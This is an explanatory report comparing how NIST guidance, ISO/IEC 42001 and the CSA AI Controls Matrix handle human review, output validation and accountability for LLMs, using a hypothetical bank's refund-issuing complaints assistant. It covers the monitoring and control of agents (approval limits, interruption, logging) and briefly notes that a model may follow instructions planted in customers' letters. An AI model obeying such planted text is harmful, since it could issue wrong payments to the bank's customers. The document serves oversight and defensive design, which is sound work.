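# Human review, output validation and accountability in security frameworks for large language models

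## What human review, output validation and accountability each do

A large language model (LLM) learns from large amounts of text and produces text, code or tool commands in response to a prompt. Banks, hospitals, law firms and public offices use LLMs to summarise records, draft letters and, increasingly, carry out small transactions. Lawmakers, financial supervisors and standards bodies ask these organisations for much the same safeguards: people should review what the model produces, a person or program should check the output before use, and a named person or body should answer for the result. Security specialists call such a safeguard a control, meaning a specific technical or organisational measure that an outsider can confirm is in place and working. The organisation that uses an AI system in its own work is the system's deployer, and the one that built it is the provider.

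Human review, output validation and accountability are easy to confuse because one clerk can seem to perform all three. A hypothetical example helps to distinguish them. A bank uses an LLM assistant to handle 2,000 complaints a day. The assistant drafts a reply to each complaint from the customer's account records. In 1,700 cases it does nothing more. In the other 300 it also issues a refund, and 20 of those refunds exceed $1,000. Issuing refunds makes the assistant an agent, which is an AI system that takes actions through tools.

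### Three controls that do different work

In human review, a person examines what the system produces or does and can approve, change or stop it. In output validation, software or a person checks a model's output before anyone or anything relies on it. A clerk who compares a draft letter with the customer's account is doing both. Validation needs a test that the output can pass or fail, such as whether the account exists or whether the refund is within the disputed charge. Review also relies on the reviewer's judgement, so it can cover questions for which nobody has written a test, such as whether a recently bereaved customer should get the letter at all.

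Accountability is a relation between people or bodies. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of research on accountability for LLM applications, starts from Mark Bovens's account, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator or a court. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and consequences may follow. The review's own definition is wider. It covers the capacity of a whole arrangement of people and systems to identify who is responsible at each stage, make them justify their choices, keep outputs traceable, and allow oversight, correction and redress. This definition includes human review, which suits a broad survey, but Bovens's is more useful for comparing controls because under it an organisation can have plenty of review without anyone being accountable. It also separates accountability from transparency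 and liability, because a bank can publish how its assistant works and pay compensation without anyone having to justify a decision.

An output can be reviewed and still have no one accountable for it. Suppose a temporary clerk at a bank approves a model-drafted letter refusing a refund, and the customer takes the case to an ombudsman. The clerk had ninety seconds and followed the draft, a software team wrote the prompt, and the provider trained the model. If the bank never decided who is accountable for refusals, its records show only that someone approved the letter.

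Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue that a reviewer's click to approve an agent's action does not transfer accountability to the reviewer. Their example is a loan-servicing agent that proposes to freeze accounts, with a reviewer who goes through three hundred proposals a day. They read EU law as requiring the deployer to put oversight in place and leaving accountability under data protection law with the organisation throughout. They call the reviewer in such a design a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure without the information or authority to prevent it. They offer this as a proposition and say that no court has yet divided responsibility between an agent's principal and its reviewer.

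A well-formed output may still be false. Suppose a customer disputes a $48 fee and the assistant issues a refund command for $480, with a real account number and a correct currency code. Software that checks only whether each field is well formed lets the command through. A stricter test that compares the amount with the account record would catch this error, but it would not catch a letter that cites a hardship policy the bank does not have. Chaturvedi and colleagues observe that a filter that looks only for broken content rules will pass a false statement that breaks none, and that a log shows that the system produced an output, not that the output is correct.

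A named owner does not make up for missing checks either. The bank's head of complaints may accept full responsibility before the ombudsman and still learn of each mistake from the customer it harmed. An organisation cannot explain or correct a wrong output if it has no way to detect the error. It also needs an audit trail, meaning records that let an outsider reconstruct what the system produced, who approved it and what happened next.

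### Why language models need these controls

Unlike a database, which returns nothing when it has no matching record, an LLM nearly always returns something, and the tone of its answer is a poor guide to whether evidence supports it. Models do hedge and decline to answer, but they may hedge on a true statement and assert a false one. Researchers call a fluent, unsupported statement a hallucination. Chaturvedi and colleagues concede that hallucination rates fall from one release to the next, so they base their argument on theorems instead of anecdotes. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved that any model whose probabilities match its training data must hallucinate at least as often as the share of facts that appear only once in those data. Another result, from the theory of computation, shows that every computable LLM must hallucinate on some inputs. Neither theorem gives the error rate of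 a bank's assistant that works from account records, and that rate may be low. But both are reasons not to go without controls while waiting for a model that never errs.

Outputs also vary between runs. An LLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token. Software usually draws from those probabilities at random, so the same complaint can yield a refund in one run and a refusal in another. A worked example in the *LAAF* review groups ten answers to one clinical question by meaning, into sets of seven, two and one. Some detection methods treat such disagreement as a warning sign. Agreement doesn't prove an answer is correct, because a model can give the same wrong answer ten times. If the bank's assistant does well on test complaints before launch, that is evidence of its general quality but only weak evidence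 about any particular letter.

Providers change a model's weights, safety filters and standing instructions after release, and deployers change the documents it works from, so the system a regulator inspects may not be the one in use a week later. An update that makes the assistant's letters more sympathetic might also make it more likely to concede a fee, even though nobody at the bank has changed anything. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that a deployer typically cannot compel the provider to announce such changes. The deployer can rely on its contract, its choice of supplier and whatever duties the law places on providers.

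Finally, other software may execute what the model writes. A reader may notice a mistake in a letter, but a mistaken refund command takes effect as soon as the payment system accepts it. Letters from customers are also a hazard, because the model may follow sentences in them that look like instructions. The framework that Chaturvedi and colleagues propose does not cover automatic execution, because it assumes that a person reviews a single output before anyone acts on it. They write that an agent may complete an action before any point of review exists, so oversight has to consist of prior authorisation, limits on what the agent may do, and a way to interrupt it and reverse its actions. Their framework therefore covers the bank's letters if a clerk reads them before posting, but not its automatic refunds.

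### In the loop, on the loop, and afterwards

"Human oversight" covers at least three arrangements, and they differ in whether a person can still prevent the harm.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve an output or action before it takes effect. The bank might require a clerk to approve every refund above $1,000. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the system while it runs and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. For example, a supervisor might watch refund totals through the day and be able to halt payments. With after-the-fact sampling, a person examines a selection of finished cases. This is too late to stop the outputs examined, but it can lead to changes in later ones.

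Organisations move away from individual approval because of the time it takes. At three minutes a case, approving all 2,000 replies would take 100 hours of work a day, approving the 300 refunds would take 15 hours, and approving only the 20 large refunds would take one hour.

Sampling takes little of a reviewer's time, but it catches few of the individual errors. Suppose 1% of the bank's 2,000 daily replies, or 20 a day, contain a serious error, and a reviewer reads 50 replies a day at random and spots every error in them. The chance that a day's sample contains at least one of the 20 is about 40%. Over five days it rises to about 92%, so the bank will probably discover a persistent fault within a working week. By then, however, 100 customers have received a wrong letter, and the reviewer will on average have seen two or three of those letters. The bank then has to search for the remaining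 customers.

Darapaneni and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and rubber-stamping when volume is high as ways individual approval can fail. Approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate, also leads reviewers to approve requests without enough scrutiny. For people who monitor a running system, Darapaneni and colleagues list fading vigilance and too many alerts. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish ceremonial review, which is a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. For substantive review, reviewers need the sources behind the output, some indication of its uncertainty, and clear criteria. Little is known about how often they manage it in practice, since most studies of oversight use simulated conditions and few measure how often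 reviewers overrule a system at work.

A bank can combine the modes according to what is at stake, with approval for the 20 large refunds, live monitoring for the other 280 and sampling for the 1,700 cases that end only in a letter. Darapaneni and colleagues identify unclear escalation as the weak point of such layered schemes. If forty refunds of $990 go out in an hour, each is below the approval threshold, and the supervisor monitoring them needs to know whether to halt payments or call someone first.

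### How binding the instruments are

Documents that ask for these controls differ in force, and two of them can use nearly the same words with very different consequences.

| Kind of instrument | Who issues it | What an organisation risks by ignoring it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | A legislature | Fines or orders from an authority or court | EU AI Act |
| Supervisor's expectation | An authority that examines firms in one sector | Criticism at the next examination, and action under the law behind the expectation | Guidance for bank examiners |
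| Voluntary framework | A public body or an association | No direct penalty | AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology |
| Certifiable standard | A standards body; independent auditors assess conformity | Refusal or loss of a certificate | ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI |

The boundaries are less firm than they look in a table. NIST's framework is voluntary, but Chaturvedi and colleagues note that it has gained practical force through federal purchasing and references in state legislation. A customer can make a certifiable standard binding on a supplier by writing it into their contract. A certificate attests that an organisation's management system meets the standard, not that a given letter to a customer is true.

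The EU Act's duties for high-risk systems become binding only on set dates, and an amending regulation moved the main deadline for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Chaturvedi and colleagues' statement that the duties have applied since 2 August 2026 is therefore out of date. In *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European Parliament's research service expects the Act to take full effect in 2028.

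A smaller difficulty is that US federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" (SI) for artificial intelligence. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs them to do so because the new term better captures the technology's promise and advancing capabilities, according to the order. The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), and the project page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* confirms that earlier publications are unchanged. Both names therefore refer to the same systems, and "SI" does not mean AI beyond human ability.

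### What research leaves unspecified

For their review, Chaturvedi and colleagues searched five databases on 31 March 2026 for peer-reviewed work published since January 2022. They found 4,512 records, or 3,825 without duplicates, and screened them by title, then abstract, then introduction and conclusion, and finally full text. Of the 122 studies that remained, 39 are conceptual papers or surveys, 33 describe technical mechanisms, 28 are empirical case studies and 22 deal with regulation or governance. They also analysed 12 regulatory and standards documents separately, as primary sources.

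The review's most useful finding for a deployer is that this literature under-specifies human oversight. Papers call for a human in the loop without stating who reviews, what the reviewer examines and when, what evidence they use, or what authority they have to overrule the system. This finding concerns the research literature, not the laws and frameworks themselves. The review finds that legal obligations are most detailed on oversight and on monitoring after deployment, where the research evidence is thinnest. It also finds that the literature has yet to supply criteria for substantive oversight under the EU Act.

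The team reports this finding without saying how many studies fall short. Its search required a term for a sector or field of use, such as healthcare or finance, so it missed general work on accountability. The team also acknowledges that no one has tested the framework it built on its findings. Still, the questions are worth asking about a real policy.

A rule such as "a human reviews every refund above $1,000" leaves open whether the review comes before payment, whether the clerk may refuse a refund or only flag it, and what the clerk sees. A clerk who has only the assistant's summary of the complaint cannot detect an error in that summary. A fuller rule would have a named complaints officer compare the proposed refund with the account entries and the customer's own letter before any money moves. It would let the officer refuse the refund or change the amount without a manager's consent,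 and require a written reason for each decision.

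## How NIST turns oversight into suggested actions and security controls

A bank that wants a rule as definite as the one for the complaints officer might look to NIST, which writes technical guidance for US government and industry but does not enforce it. NIST's documents on AI range from one-sentence descriptions of good practice to numbered security controls that an assessor can test. The idea that a person should check consequential outputs appears in all of them, but it is much firmer in some than in others.

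NIST's broadest statement on oversight is in its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), released in January 2023. The framework divides AI risk management into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), each with subcategories that describe desired outcomes. GOVERN 3.2 calls for policies that define and differentiate people's roles in working with AI systems and overseeing them. MAP 3.5 calls for human oversight processes to be defined, assessed and documented, and GOVERN 2.3 calls for executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. These subcategories don't specify whether a clerk must see a refund before the money leaves. The bank could satisfy all three by approving every refund, or by reading fifty already-posted letters each day, provided it wrote the policy down and assigned the roles.

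NIST was revising the framework in December 2025, as the US government's AI Action Plan had directed, according to a footnote in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). The subcategory numbers above are from the 2023 version and may change in the revision.

### Suggested actions for generative AI

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), number AI 600-1, is a companion to the framework of the same name and is easier to identify by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile. A profile applies the framework to one setting or technology, in this case systems that generate text, images or other content. The Generative AI Profile describes twelve risks and then lists suggested actions under selected subcategories of the framework. Each action has an identifier and a tag for the risks it addresses.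 For example, GV-3.2-001 is the first action under GOVERN 3.2.

Two of the twelve risks directly concern human review. One is confabulation, NIST's word for hallucination, which also covers output that departs from the prompt or contradicts the system's earlier output. NIST warns that a model may confabulate the reasoning and citations it gives to support an answer. A clerk at the bank therefore can't take a letter's reference to a hardship policy as evidence that the policy exists.

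The other risk, "human-AI configuration", concerns how people and systems work together. People may trust a system too much, become emotionally attached to it, or reject useful output out of aversion to machines. NIST includes automation bias in this risk, so in its scheme reviewers can cause errors as well as catch them.

GOVERN 3.2 is where one would expect to find the rule about checking outputs, and NIST lists five actions there:

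- GV-3.2-001: support oversight with independent evaluations, as thorough as the risks warrant.
- GV-3.2-002: consider adjusting roles over the life of a large or complex system, for example in testing, content moderation and incident response.
- GV-3.2-003: define acceptable use for chatbots and decision-making tasks, including the queries a system should refuse.
- GV-3.2-004: establish policies for user feedback, with thorough instructions and any means of recourse.
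- GV-3.2-005: carry out threat modelling, which means working out in advance how a system might be attacked or cause harm.

The fourth could help a customer who receives a wrong letter, but none of the five has a person approve an output before it takes effect. The actions closest to that are scattered through the rest of the document. The right-hand column below applies them to the hypothetical bank.

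| Action | What NIST suggests | What the bank might do |
|---|---|---|
| MP-2.3-001 | Compare outputs with known correct answers, using human and automated methods | Run old complaints with settled outcomes through the assistant |
| MP-2.3-003 | Use and document fact-checking techniques | Compare every fee in a letter with the account |
| MS-2.5-003 | Verify sources and citations before launch and during operation | Look up each policy that a letter cites |
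| MS-2.6-004 | Review outputs for validity and safety, including generated code | Inspect refund commands as well as letters |
| MG-3.2-008 | Use human moderators where appropriate, and where models perform poorly | Send hardship cases to a clerk |
| MS-4.2-004 | Record cases in which people or other systems override the model | Log each refund that an officer changes |
| GV-1.6-003 | Consider listing oversight roles in the inventory of AI systems | Put the complaints officer's name in the assistant's entry |
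| GV-6.2-007 | Review supplier contracts for clear responsibility for incidents and later changes | Agree who answers for an update that alters refunds |

MG-3.2-008 comes closest to putting a human in the loop, though it does not specify whether the moderator acts before or after release. It also depends heavily on the words "where appropriate". The only specific setting it names is one where models have been shown to perform poorly, which is a condition about accuracy rather than stakes. If the assistant did well on large refunds in testing, the bank could read the action as giving no reason to review them, even though a rare mistake on a large refund costs the most.

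AI 600-1 also has gaps. It has no suggested actions for MAP 3.5, the framework's subcategory on human oversight, or for GOVERN 2.3, on executive responsibility. MAP 2.2 concerns how people may use and oversee a system's output, yet both actions under it deal with data sources and external networks. Under MS-4.2-004, the organisation records overrides and then examines whether they relate to content provenance (the origin and history of a piece of content), but an officer will seldom change a refund for that reason.

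AI 600-1 probably omits some of the framework's subcategories because NIST limited the working group behind it to governance, content provenance, testing before deployment and incident disclosure. NIST says it may add the missing subcategories later and encourages organisations to keep applying the framework itself, so the gaps do not suggest that it considers oversight unimportant. But a bank that used AI 600-1 as a checklist could complete it without deciding who reviews what.

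### Human checks in the Cyber AI Profile

The draft by Megas and colleagues, IR 8596, covers only cybersecurity. It builds on a different NIST document, the Cybersecurity Framework, which many security departments already use. For each of the framework's 106 subcategories, the draft sets out considerations under three focus areas: "Secure" (protecting the AI systems an organisation uses), "Defend" (using AI to protect the organisation) and "Thwart" (resisting attackers who use AI). Each subcategory also gets a priority in each focus area: 1 for high, 2 for moderate and 3 for "foundational". Megas and colleagues call the ratings subjective and add that foundational doesn't mean low.

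The draft is clearer about responsibility than AI 600-1. Under GV.RR-02, which covers roles and authorities, the organisation makes a human responsible for the actions of an AI system. This consideration applies to all three focus areas, with priorities ranging from 1 for Defend to 3 for Secure. Under GV.RR-03, staff who manage AI systems have enough authority and budget for the task, which partly protects reviewers from blame for errors they had no power to prevent. Naming a responsible person still falls short of accountability in Bovens's sense, because nobody outside the organisation is there to demand an explanation.

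The draft's most specific passage on checking outputs is under GV.OC-05, which concerns services the organisation depends on. Megas and colleagues suggest human-in-the-loop checks and confidence thresholds that indicate whether an output is reliable enough to act on. At the bank, this might mean that a refund goes out automatically if the assistant's confidence score is above 0.95 and otherwise goes to a clerk. The draft gives no figure for the threshold, and the passage doesn't explain how to establish that the scores track accuracy. The arrangement depends on that, because a wrong refund with a score of 0.97 would never reach the clerk. The bank would have to compare scores with outcomes on settled complaints before relying on them.

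GV.PO-01 adds human review before decisions about risk, to catch both false alarms and missed threats. Under GV.OV-03, the organisation measures precision, recall and the rate at which people override the system. Precision is the share of a tool's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real problems that it finds. Megas and colleagues appear to have the AI tool in mind, but the same measures work for reviewers, and an override rate means little without them. If the bank's officers review 400 large refunds in a month and change two, the override rate is 0.5%. That could mean that the assistant is rarely wrong or that the officers are not reading its proposals. If a later audit finds that ten of the 400 proposed refunds were wrong, including the two that the officers changed, the officers' precision was 100% but their recall was only 20%.

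These passages on human checks all belong to the Defend focus area, so they concern AI that a security team uses, for instance to block suspicious traffic. The bank's complaints assistant belongs under Secure, where the draft gives customer service as an example. For Secure, GV.PO-01 and GV.OV-03 have priority 3 and a single remark, that standard cybersecurity practices apply. GV.OC-05 has priority 1, but its advice is that users should know how to recognise and respond to the system's mistakes. Apart from a general observation under GV.OC-03 that legal compliance will require human oversight, the governance part of the Secure column contains nothing about a person checking outputs. The bank should probably borrow from the Defend column.

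### What the 2026 working sessions proposed

NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft and held a series of online sessions on the main disputes in spring 2026. Commenters found the three priority levels unclear and wanted to know how NIST had arrived at them. NIST's preferred option, given in its *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the 28 April session, is to drop all three.

They also objected to the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which the draft repeats in many of its tables. NIST proposes to write instead that it identified no AI-specific considerations for a cybersecurity programme. It considered two new definitions of the phrase, one of which would have reminded organisations to apply safeguards to AI components and their "output and action channels" so that results stay verifiable. NIST prefers the other, which says the existing programme is sufficient within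 acceptable risk. The preferred definition is tidier, but the reminder would have been useful to a deployer in the Secure column because it covered the model's outputs and actions.

The session of 5 May dealt with agents. In NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for that session, NIST considers a separate section on agents, or agent examples in every subcategory, and prefers to add material only where agents make a real difference. Its reason is that the profile should stay neutral between kinds of AI. The examples it offers for discussion are much more concrete than the December draft. Organisations would:

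- define when a human must be in the loop or on the loop, especially for high-impact or irreversible actions
- set transaction limits, and require step-up approval (an extra authorisation) for sensitive operations
- check the format of outputs by software, and require confirmation or a second validation for high-risk actions
- log prompts, retrieved content, tool calls, the identities of users and agents, and approvals
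- keep the means to disable an agent's identity, undo its actions and shut it down.

A transaction limit would deal with the forty refunds of $990 that fall below the bank's approval threshold. Suppose small refunds normally total about $4,000 an hour and the bank sets an hourly limit of $10,000. The assistant could then issue ten of these refunds, and the eleventh would wait for a person. The loss before anyone intervened would be at most $9,900 instead of $39,600. The supervisor would no longer have to notice the pattern unaided, though someone would still have to decide whether the eleventh refund was genuine.

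These are discussion topics, and NIST has not adopted them as text. They do show that NIST's staff can describe oversight of agents specifically enough to build and test it.

### How an overlay adapts existing controls

Organisations can find safeguards already in that form in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. US federal agencies must apply it to their information systems, and many other organisations choose to. Few adopt the whole catalogue. Most start from a baseline, a ready-made selection of controls for systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact, and adjust it.

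An overlay is a set of such adjustments that a community can share. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that its writers can select controls from the catalogue, modify them for particular risks, add guidance on how to apply them, and set parameters. A parameter is a blank in a control's wording, such as how often to do something, that the organisation would otherwise fill in itself.

An annotated outline that NIST (2026) issued for a January workshop shows how this works for predictive AI, with examples about forecasting machine failures and screening job applicants. The existing control on vulnerability scanning, RA-5, leaves the frequency blank. The outline fills it in with scans when the system is deployed, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that reflect the risk. The outline keeps the wording of AC-6, the control on least privilege, but adds guidance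 that extends it to AI agents and other non-human identities and suggests that they should not share accounts.

The outline works through eleven controls in this way. It adds guidance to all eleven and a parameter to one, and changes none of their requirements. NIST stresses that the list is incomplete, but so far the overlay is mostly commentary on existing controls, so an assessor who knows the catalogue won't need to learn a new one.

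A limitation that matters more for human review is that the method starts from attacks. NIST builds the overlays by taking a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and mapping the attacks to controls that counter them. An overlay should therefore help against someone who hides instructions in a customer's letter. But a model can confabulate a hardship policy without any attack, and although controls chosen by this method may happen to catch that error, the method doesn't ensure that they will.

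NIST hasn't yet published the generative overlay, which would cover the bank's letters. The outline lists it as the third of five planned documents, NISTIR 8605B. A later document, 8605D, would cover agents, including the one handling refunds. NIST planned to release public drafts of an introductory volume and the predictive overlay by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June), and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. The January outline is still the only overlay text on the project page, which NIST last updated on 20 October 2026, when it renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS. The page lists five proposed use cases, including LLM assistants, single agents and groups of agents, but has no draft for any of those three.

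### An illustrative overlay for the complaints assistant

The table below uses three existing controls from the catalogue to show how an overlay could bind the bank. It paraphrases their requirements and fills in their blanks. The settings and tests are illustrative and do not come from NIST.

| Control | What it requires | Setting for the bank | A test it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI-15, information output filtering | Validate the output of named programs against expected content | Refunds must match the account and not exceed the disputed charge; letters may cite only policies on the bank's list | Submit a $480 refund for a $48 dispute |
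| AC-3(2), dual authorisation | Enforce approval by two authorised people for named actions | Every refund above $1,000 | Try to pay $1,200 with one approval |
| AU-10, non-repudiation | Keep irrefutable evidence that a person, or a process acting for one, performed named actions | Each proposal, approval, change and refusal of a refund | Pick ten payments and ask for proof of who approved each |

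The three controls cover different failures. SI-15 would stop the $480 refund without human review. It would also catch an invented policy if the bank kept its list up to date, but not a letter that cites a real policy and misapplies it.

AC-3(2) requires approval from two people, so the assistant's proposal can't count as one of the approvals. At three minutes per approval, approving 20 large refunds a day would take two hours of staff time instead of one. A bank that wants only one officer's approval could use the parent control, AC-3, which enforces whatever access rules an organisation sets. It would configure the payment system so that the assistant can propose a large refund but only an officer can release it. Under either control, software blocks the payment until it is approved, which a written policy alone cannot do. Neither control ensures that anyone reads the case, and two officers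 who trust each other may each assume that the other has checked it.

AU-10 would help the bank answer the ombudsman. It covers a process acting on a person's behalf, which fits an agent well. But if six clerks share a login, or the assistant acts under an officer's account, the record cannot show who decided. The bank would therefore first have to follow the advice in NIST's outline against shared identities.

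NIST lists SI-15 and AC-3 as further candidates for the predictive overlay, along with AU-2 and AU-6, which cover logging events and reviewing the logs. The list does not include AC-3(2), on dual authorisation, or AU-10. The overlays are written for organisations that already have the moderate baseline in place, and that baseline does not include AC-3(2), AU-10 or SI-15. If the generative or agent overlay also left out dual authorisation, a bank could apply the baseline and the overlay in full and still let its assistant pay out any sum without a second person's approval.

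### Whether anyone can fail a suggested action

A bank can fail a control whose blanks have been filled in, but it's hard to see how it could fail AI 600-1. NIST describes the document's use as voluntary and leaves each organisation to work out which actions are relevant to it. If an assessor found that no person reviewed the assistant's letters, the bank could reply that it had considered human moderation and judged it inappropriate, which would be consistent with MG-3.2-008. Many other actions begin with "consider" or "establish policies", and a bank can do either without changing the letters.

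One remedy is to arrange the actions in levels. *Comments on NISTs Draft Profile on Generative AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommended grouping them by the maturity of the organisation and of the necessary technology. GovAI was partly concerned that some actions were not yet feasible, because some developers had no internal audit function and some methods for identifying AI-generated content were not ready for use. Levels would also let an outsider say that a large bank had not done what even a beginner should. The final version does not have them.

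NIST makes its clearest case for flexibility when it argues for dropping the priority levels from the Cyber AI Profile. Hospitals, shops and power companies use AI differently and answer to different regulators, so one ranking would suit few of them. An organisation using two NIST profiles might find the same subcategory ranked differently in each. Something that is a priority today may also become routine in a year. NIST also points out that a low rating could keep a security team from getting money for something critical in its own setting.

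These are good reasons not to rank subcategories for everyone, but they aren't reasons against setting a minimum. NIST reports a comment suggesting agreed minimum standards for such things as monitoring data, agents' privileges and tests before a system returns to service. Without ranking anything, such a standard could require a person to approve an agent's money transfers above a limit that the deployer sets.

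Control AC-3(2) in SP 800-53 requires two people to approve certain actions and leaves each organisation to specify which ones, so a corner shop and a clearing bank can use the same control. If the bank specifies payments over $1,000, a $1,200 payment with one approval violates the control, and an assessor can demonstrate this in a few minutes. NIST could write its suggested actions in the same form with little loss of flexibility.

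This is weak because the bank chooses the figure. It could enter $1 million, more than any complaint about fees will ever reach, and still pass every test. Someone outside the team that runs the assistant has to judge whether the figure is sensible and be able to insist on a lower one. NIST can't force a private bank to lower it, so an auditor, a supervisor or a customer large enough to set terms has to do this.

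## Controls that auditors check in ISO/IEC 42001 and the CSA AI Controls Matrix

An independent auditor can ask the bank why it chose its approval limit and whether anyone follows it. Auditors can work from two documents. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI, but leaves most of the detail to the organisation. The AI Controls Matrix, a control catalogue from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, is more specific and includes instructions for auditors.

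### How an organisation sets the rules for its own audit

ISO/IEC 42001 shares its structure with ISO's standards for quality and for information security. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), clauses 4 to 10 follow a cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting, and Annex A adds 38 controls under nine objectives. An organisation assesses the risks of its AI systems, and also assesses the impact of any system that could seriously affect people. ISO/IEC 42005 covers the impact assessment in more detail.

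Suppose the bank identifies a risk that its complaints assistant will pay a large refund to the wrong customer, and decides that an officer must approve every refund above $1,000. Clause 6.1.3, as quoted in the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained*, requires the organisation to "determine all controls that are necessary" for its chosen risk treatment, then compare them with Annex A to find any it missed. The bank need not adopt all 38 Annex A controls. According to RiskProfs' *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List*, a consultancy's guide, an organisation selects the controls that apply, justifies its exclusions and documents both in a statement of applicability. A bank that buys a finished model might exclude the control on preparing training data because the provider does the training.

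Auditors then compare what the bank does with the standard and with the bank's own documents. If the procedure requires approval for payments above $1,000 and the auditors find three that were made without it, they record a non-conformity, which the bank has to correct. If the procedure sets the limit at $1 million, they can ask which risk assessment supports that figure and may record a finding if the answer is poor, but they can't set a different limit themselves. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

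### What an auditor would ask the bank for

Two crosswalks, which match one framework's entries with another's, list many of the control titles related to review and accountability. The crosswalk from the AI Verify Foundation (2024), a Singapore body that promotes AI testing, covers the controls on a system's life cycle, and the one from NIST covers those on responsible use and suppliers. The evidence in the right-hand column below is an illustration for the hypothetical bank.

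| Annex A control | What it covers | Evidence from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| A.3.2 Roles and responsibilities | Who does what | The complaints officer's written role, and an interview to see whether the officer knows it |
| A.3.3 Reporting of concerns | A way to raise worries about the organisation's AI | A clerk's report that letters cite a missing policy, and what the bank did about it |
| A.6.2.4 Verification and validation | Tests, and criteria for using them | Results on settled complaints, with pass marks that the bank set beforehand |
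| A.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring | Performance, repairs and updates | Alerts on refund totals, and checks after the provider's last update |
| A.6.2.8 Event logs | Records, at least while the system is in use | Log entries for ten refunds that the auditor picks |
| A.9.2 and A.9.3 Responsible use | Processes and objectives for using AI | The approval rule, with examples of refusals and changes |
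| A.10.2 and A.10.3 Responsibilities and suppliers | Division of duties with outside parties | A contract term on who tests a new model version before it handles refunds |

Most of these rows would need more than a written policy. SureCloud's *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls* tells companies to prepare a test report against defined thresholds, a record of who approved deployment, and event logs. It says a common gap is an approval step that exists on paper but that no software enforces. Sprinto's *ISO 42001 Human Oversight* adds that an organisation must show who can intervene and how, justify its choice between approval and monitoring, and produce records of real interventions. Both companies sell compliance software, so their lists are a guide to how firms prepare for audits, not to what every auditor demands.

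None of the 38 control titles in ISO/IEC 42001 mentions human oversight. The closest provision is Annex B's guidance on A.9.3, which recommends but does not require reviewers who check a system's outputs and have authority to override them. A bank that relies on nightly sampling could therefore be certified, provided its risk assessment supports that choice.

ISO and its partner body are preparing separate guidance, ISO/IEC 42105, on human oversight of AI systems. ISS's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025), the catalogue entry at Serbia's standards institute, shows that the draft reached stage 40.20, the start of international voting, on 24 November 2025. The guidance will apply to all types of organisation and extends an earlier specification on keeping automated systems controllable. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025) lists 16 February 2026 as the deadline for public comments in Germany. BSI's *BS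 ISO/IEC 42105* (2025), the British entry, gives 24 November 2025 as the publication date. The finished document may give auditors a common vocabulary for judging human review, but because it is guidance, it won't contain requirements that a bank could fail to meet.

### More specific controls in the AI Controls Matrix

The CSA first released its matrix in 2025 with 243 control objectives. Version 1.1 has 247 in 18 domains (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). The domains include data centres, human resources and model security, which has 13 controls. The matrix includes everything in the CSA's older catalogue for cloud services, so a company that already uses that catalogue can extend it.

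Bregkou describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a set of requirements and high-level objectives, and the matrix as a way to put them into practice. In the CSA's own comparison, 145 of the matrix's 247 controls (59%) have no gap with ISO/IEC 42001, 97 have a partial gap and five have a full gap. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 has 38 controls, so even with the clauses added, many of the matrix's controls must share an ISO counterpart. "No gap" therefore probably means that both documents cover a subject, even if one requires more of the bank than the other.

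GRC-15, the control on human supervision, requires the organisation to establish, execute and assess processes and technical measures to "ensure human oversight and control of the AI system", in line with regulation and its own risk management. That wording alone is hardly firmer than NIST's one-line outcomes, but the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) explains how to apply it. Under these guidelines, a customer requires supervision for outputs that affect people's rights, finances or legal exposure, and defines thresholds, such as a risk level or a confidence score, above or below which a person must review an output before anyone acts on it. The customer then assigns and trains reviewers, and regularly assesses whether the supervision works. Further steps, meant for every kind of organisation, include recording reviews, overrides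 and escalations, and providing a means of appeal.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) lists six checks under GRC-15. Five cover whether the measures are documented, lawful, proportionate to risk, in operation and up to date. For the other, the auditor inspects whether the organisation monitors the measures against "efficacy and efficiency metrics". This check comes closest to testing whether reviewers catch errors, but the guidelines name no metric and set no minimum. A bank that tracked only how many minutes each approval takes would have an efficiency metric but would not know its error rate.

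AIS-10, on output validation, requires the organisation to validate, filter, modify or block "output against adversarial patterns, failure patterns and unwanted behaviour". An invented hardship policy in a bank's letter is surely a failure pattern. But the six checks for auditors concern insecure or adversarial outputs, agents with more power than their task needs, and staged attacks to test the defences. An auditor who followed them literally could pass the bank even if its letters were often wrong, as long as they were secure.

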